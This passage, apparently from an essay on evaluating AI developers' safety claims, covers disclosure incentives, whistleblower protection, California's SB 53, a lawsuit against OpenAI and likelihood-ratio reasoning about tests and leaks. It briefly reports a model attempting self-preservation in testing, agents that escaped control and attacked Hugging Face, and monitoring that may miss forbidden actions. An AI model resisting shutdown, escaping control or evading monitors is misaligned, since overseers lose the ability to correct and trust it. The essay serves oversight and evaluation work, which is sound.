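| Anthropic's model found serious flaws in widely used software | A very capable model | The people who maintain the software |
| Anthropic's model tried to preserve itself in extreme circumstances | Possibly a capable model | Researchers who repeat the test |
| OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it, days later | Nothing a company would want to advertise | Hugging Face |

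The attack itself might impress a customer who wanted a capable model, but the delay in noticing it would not.

Whether an admission shows competence depends on who found the problem. Anthropic's own testers found the self-preservation attempts, so somebody there knew how to look for them. OpenAI was candid in its statement about Hugging Face, but the statement shows that the company's monitoring failed.

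The number of admissions is a poor guide for the same reason. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A developer that reports none may have better control or may not be monitoring for such incidents. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring system blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026. That low rate could similarly mean that the agents behaved well or that the system missed a lot. Planting some forbidden actions and counting how many the system blocks would help show which.

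### Freedom for staff to speak

The public learned what happened to OpenAI's 20% pledge because people close to the team talked. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, resigned and wrote publicly that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Kahn's other sources insisted on anonymity, and some feared losing their shares in the company. Departing employees had to sign an agreement that let OpenAI take back vested shares if they criticized the company or mentioned the clause. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork.

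Letting staff speak is a small burden for an honest developer but dangerous for one that lies. Suppose 30 employees know that a published result is false. If fear of losing their shares keeps each employee's chance of reporting it down to 0.5%, the chance that at least one does is 14%. If being free to speak raises each employee's chance to 2%, the chance that at least one reports it rises to 45%. In the earlier example of when forging pays, a fake that cost 5 was worth making only if the chance of detection was below about 32%, so this change alone would make it not worth making.

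Brundage would go further and pay people who expose false claims, as the SEC does for financial fraud. He warns that such a scheme must not reward people for leaking secrets or for causing the misconduct they report.

Letting staff speak freely does less to expose honest incompetence, because staff can't report a weakness that none of them has noticed. They may still know that management ignored their requests or cut their testing time. A judge should read the company's standard exit agreement and ask some former employees whether they signed anything else.

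### What California's law adds

SB 53 penalizes a large developer for not following its published safety framework, so a promise in the framework becomes a legal obligation and is riskier to make. The developer can still weaken the framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If it redacts a document, it must describe what it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to manage and disclose their risks while giving government the power to check.

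The text of the law, as AGORA reproduces it, leaves some gaps.

- The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk covers every developer of a frontier model, but the civil penalty applies only to those with revenues above $500 million.
- The maximum of $1 million is per violation, so several false statements could cost more, but only the state's Attorney General can sue.
- Developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, but a loss of control generally counts only if it causes death or injury, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Many of OpenAI's 80 incidents may not have qualified. The California Assembly's analysis records that amendments had narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm.
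- The law protects employees who report dangers to the authorities or to certain colleagues. It covers only those whose job involves the risk of critical incidents, and it doesn't mention journalists.

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, accusing it of deceptive safety claims, as Scripps News reported in *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). The front page of the complaint cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, while breaking its own policies and missing signs that its agents had escaped. It also accuses the company of answering subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. The court has yet to rule on these allegations.

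A subpoena lets officials compare what a company published with what its staff wrote to each other, which makes a lie more likely to be detected. An investigation proves nothing by itself. Losing in court could also harm OpenAI far more than a $1 million fine, since California wants an order that would force the company to change how it works.

Penalties for false statements don't apply to a developer that believes what it says, but liability for harm can, and an incompetent developer is more likely to cause harm. Suppose approval is worth 100 and an accident would do 1,000 of damage. If they agreed to cover the damage, a competent developer with a 1% chance of an accident would expect to pay 10, and an incompetent one with a 15% chance would expect to pay 150. Only the competent developer would agree, so accepting liability would distinguish the two.

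That works only if the incompetent developer knows its own odds and could pay in full. If it could pay only 500 before going bankrupt, it would expect to pay only 75 and would agree too. An insurer that examined the developer before setting a price would help with both problems.

### Whether liability discourages candour

A developer that admits a failure gives its opponents evidence. California's complaint uses OpenAI's own statements against it, including those about the 80 losses of control and the late discovery of the attack on Hugging Face. This gives other companies a reason to disclose less. But the complaint also criticizes OpenAI for withholding details, so withholding information carries legal risk too.

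The effect depends on how the law treats faults that a developer reports compared with those it hides. Suppose a known fault costs the developer 50 in lost sales and legal claims, and outsiders would discover it 20% of the time. Hiding it then costs 10 on average. The penalty for concealment would have to be above 200 to make hiding the fault cost more than admitting it. If the law halved the cost of self-reported faults, a penalty above 75 would be enough.

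Confidential reporting can also make candour less risky for developers. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and from January 2027 the state will publish only anonymized summaries. In Ding's model, adding a confidential channel makes rivals less likely to speed up after each public warning. The drawback is that a confidential admission doesn't embarrass the developer much, and customers and outside researchers can't check it.

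A judge should also consider when the developer admitted the failure. A developer that disclosed it before any journalist, victim or regulator knew gave up a real chance of keeping it secret, but one that disclosed it a week after a subpoena may only have been admitting what investigators were about to find.

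## Combining the evidence in a worked example

A developer that admits its failures promptly may still have tested its model badly, so a judge has to weigh candour with the other evidence. Suppose a developer wants approval to release a new model. It sends the judge a safety policy, a model card and the results of six tests for dangerous capabilities, all negative. The judge then asks for transcripts of its own choosing and gives the developer's testing team a planted-flaw test. The figures in this example are illustrative.

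The judge first asks whether the developer did the work, meaning that a competent team tested the model thoroughly. A developer that didn't do the work may have lied, or it may have tested badly and believed the results.

### Likelihood ratios

The likelihood ratio of an item of evidence is the chance of seeing it if the developer did the work, divided by the chance of seeing it if the developer did not. Kamitani and Shirakawa use a ratio of this kind to measure how much a convincing appearance should count.

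The judge multiplies the odds by each item's ratio. If the odds start even (1 to 1), an item with a ratio of 4 makes them 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. The table starts from even odds and adds one item at a time.

| Item | Chance if the developer did the work | Chance if it did not | Likelihood ratio | Probability that it did the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | 99% | 90% | 1.1 | 52% |
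| Model card | 91% | 70% | 1.3 | 59% |
| Six null results | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 63% |
| Transcripts pass the judge's checks | 88% | 22% | 4 | 87% |
| Team finds at least nine of ten planted flaws | 74% | 2% | 37 | 99.6% |

The policy, card and null results may run to hundreds of pages, but they only raise the probability from 50% to 63%. Even 63% may be too high, because careless testers are more likely to find nothing. If 80% of developers that had not done the work would report six null results, the ratio would be 0.75, and the null results would count against the developer.

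The transcripts are stronger evidence because the judge chose them, but their ratio is only 4 because a developer that ran weak tests would also have genuine transcripts of those tests.

Sending more paperwork could lower the probability that the developer did the work. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) describes how an extra piece of weak evidence can make a claim less likely if stronger evidence would have been easy to supply. A developer that did the work could send its transcripts within the hour. Suppose 10% of such developers would send another long summary instead, compared with 40% of developers that didn't do the work. The summary would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.25, and the probability would fall from 63% to 30%.

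### How a leak limits the planted-flaw test

The weak team in the earlier example has about a four in a million chance of passing by luck. If luck were its only way to pass, the likelihood ratio would be about 175,000. But if there is a 2% chance that the list of flaws leaked, a developer that had not done the work would pass about 2% of the time, and the ratio would fall to 0.74/0.02, or 37.

With a 2% chance of a leak, the ratio can't exceed 50, however hard the test is. Planting 20 flaws and setting the pass mark at 15 would raise it only to 49. Keeping the original ten flaws but cutting the chance of a leak to 0.5% would raise it to 147. The easiest way round a test therefore limits how strong the evidence from it can be. DNA evidence has the same limit. A one in a billion chance of a coincidental match means much less if the laboratory mixes up samples one time in 1,000.

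A 2% chance of a leak is plausible. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American auditors, found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it examined in its 2013 inspections. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), the firm then hired one of the board's staff, and senior people at KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. In 2016 they had staff revise the workpapers for some of those audits after the firm had issued its reports. KPMG's inspection results improved substantially. The group got the list again in 2017, but others at the firm found out and reported it.

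KPMG's $50 million settlement also covered cheating in its internal training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). Some staff had changed the server's instructions to set their own pass mark, and often passed with less than 25% of the answers right. Anyone judging a test result therefore needs to control the marking as well as the answers.

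### Items that share a source

Multiplying the ratios in the table works only because the judge estimated each one after allowing for the items above it. Suppose the judge had instead checked the transcripts' timestamps, token counts and speed as three separate items. Honest developers pass all three checks. A quarter of dishonest developers have software that writes consistent fake logs, so they also pass all three, and the rest fail all three. Each check has a ratio of 4, and multiplying them gives 64, which would take the judge from even odds to a 98% probability that the developer is honest. But anyone who passes one check passes the others, so the combined ratio is still 4, which gives a probability of 80%.

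Most items overlap only partly. Kamitani and Shirakawa give a formula for how many independent items *n* correlated ones are worth:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *ρ* is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 items are worth about nine independent ones, and no number of items is worth more than ten.

Too much agreement can even be a bad sign. *Too good to be true* (Gunn et al., 2016) modelled police line-ups in which each witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. It also assumed that one line-up in 100 is so biased that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. Starting from even odds, three unanimous witnesses make guilt about 94% likely by the paper's formula, but thirteen make it only 52% likely, because thirteen witnesses would rarely all agree unless the line-up was biased. Ten favourable reports from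 evaluators that all used the developer's own testing software could have the same problem.

Records are harder to forge when they come from separate organizations. If the judge gets a cloud company's bill and a laboratory's report directly from each, the forger needs an accomplice at both, and the two records have to agree. Suppose each accomplice independently has a 20% chance of giving the fraud away. The chance that at least one does is 36%. Under the earlier cut-off of 32% for a cheap fake, the forger would accept the risk of one accomplice but not of two.

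This protection disappears if the organizations are not really separate, for instance because the developer is the biggest customer of both. Safety engineers face a similar problem with "multi-legged" arguments, which support one claim with several lines of evidence. Littlewood and Wright, in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, compare the informal case for these arguments to the case for using several versions of the same software. Either approach can fail if all the versions or arguments share a mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, calculate that two lines of evidence that each give 49% confidence in a claim give 74% together if they are independent. If they are not, the combined confidence could be anywhere from 49% to 98%.

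### When one item fails

Suppose everything else stays the same, but the team fails the planted-flaw test. A competent team fails 26% of the time and a developer that has not done the work fails 98% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 0.27. The probability that the developer did the work falls from 87% to 65%.

The judge can learn much more from the actual score. A competent team would hardly ever find as few as five of the ten flaws, so a score of five would reduce the probability to 28%, and a score of two would reduce it to less than one in 100,000.

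Now suppose the team passes the planted-flaw test, but the transcripts fail the judge's checks. According to the table, 12% of developers that did the work would fail these checks, compared with 78% of those that didn't, so the ratio is 0.15. The failed checks lower the probability that the developer did the work from 63% to 21%, and the planted-flaw test then raises it to 91%.

That would be too generous if the transcripts look forged, because a developer that forges transcripts is also more likely to have obtained the list of flaws. If the judge puts the chance of a leak at 20%, the planted-flaw test has a ratio of only 3.7, and the final probability is 49%. A broken logging tool, by contrast, would give no reason to suspect a leak.

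### Whether the system is safe

The 99.6% is the probability that the developer did the work, not that the model is safe. Thorough testers may find that a model is dangerous, and even good testers miss problems.

The gap matters most when the developer claims that the risk is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg point out in *Probing the Improbable* (2008) that a report's estimate of a risk holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe if it is. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure.

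Suppose the developer's safety case claims a risk of one in ten million a year. The judge thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and would put the risk at one in 1,000 if it is flawed or if the developer didn't do the work. The overall risk is then about one in 71,000. If the judge were certain that the developer did the work, the risk would fall only to about one in 99,000, because most of it comes from possible flaws in the argument. Ord and colleagues recommend adding a second, independent argument, since both would then have to be wrong.

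A safety case may also depend on several steps all succeeding. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines an invented claim that a developer would take its system offline within seven days of a new kind of cyberattack. The developer would have to detect the attack, revise its safety case and shut the system down. With confidence of 60%, 90% and 80% in the evidence for these steps, and some doubt about the assumptions, overall confidence was about 20%. Overall confidence of 95% would require about 99.3% confidence in each of the argument's seven components.

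Those calculations multiply the components as if they were independent, although the same team and budget might be behind all three steps. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend multiplying as a general method, because it makes long arguments look weak even when the extra steps make them more careful. They still consider it right for cases like this one, where every step has to work.

### The objection of false precision

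The judge guessed every number in this example, and 99.6% looks far more exact than guesses can justify. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that some experts distrust such figures for this reason. Before the Challenger shuttle disaster, managers relied on overly optimistic numerical risk estimates, although engineers were seriously concerned about the seals in cold weather. But words can mislead too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, decision-makers interpreted "fair chance" in different ways.

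They reply that numbers can help people reason if nobody mistakes them for measurements. Barrett and colleagues similarly found it hard to put numbers on confidence, but thought that trying could improve a safety case. They had 50 instances of a language model act as experts and estimate probabilities, which makes the process easier to repeat. But the instances probably share many of the same blind spots. If their errors had a correlation of even 0.1, the 50 instances would be equivalent to between eight and nine independent experts.

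A judge can find out which guesses matter by changing them.

| Change | Probability that the developer did the work |
|---|---|
| None | 99.6% |
| The policy, card and null results are worth nothing | 99.3% |
| The transcripts have a ratio of 2 instead of 4 | 99.2% |
| The judge starts at 10% instead of 50% | 97% |
| The chance of a leak is 20% instead of 2% | 96% |
| All four | 45% |

No single change makes much difference, but all four together reverse the verdict. Without giving an exact probability, the judge could reasonably report that the developer very probably did the work, provided the list of flaws stayed secret.

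### What to request next

Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking doubts partly by how much they could affect the conclusion and how much effort they would take to resolve. This judge is already fairly sure that the developer did the work, so most of the remaining effort should go into finding out whether the model is safe. The requests below start with the one that takes the least effort.

1. Ask who could see the list of planted flaws before the test. This takes about an hour and deals with the most important guess in the example.
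2. Ask which planted flaw the team missed, if any, and phone the testers to find out why. If they missed a hidden tendency to sabotage code, their null result on sabotage is worth much less.
3. Ask the cloud company directly for the bill covering the test period, and compare it with the logs. This might take a few days.
4. Pay an outside tester to repeat the two most important null results with ten times the token budget.
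5. Commission a "risk case", in which outsiders argue that the model is dangerous. Clymer and colleagues recommend reviewing one alongside the safety case. It could take weeks, but it is the request most likely to expose a flaw in the developer's argument.
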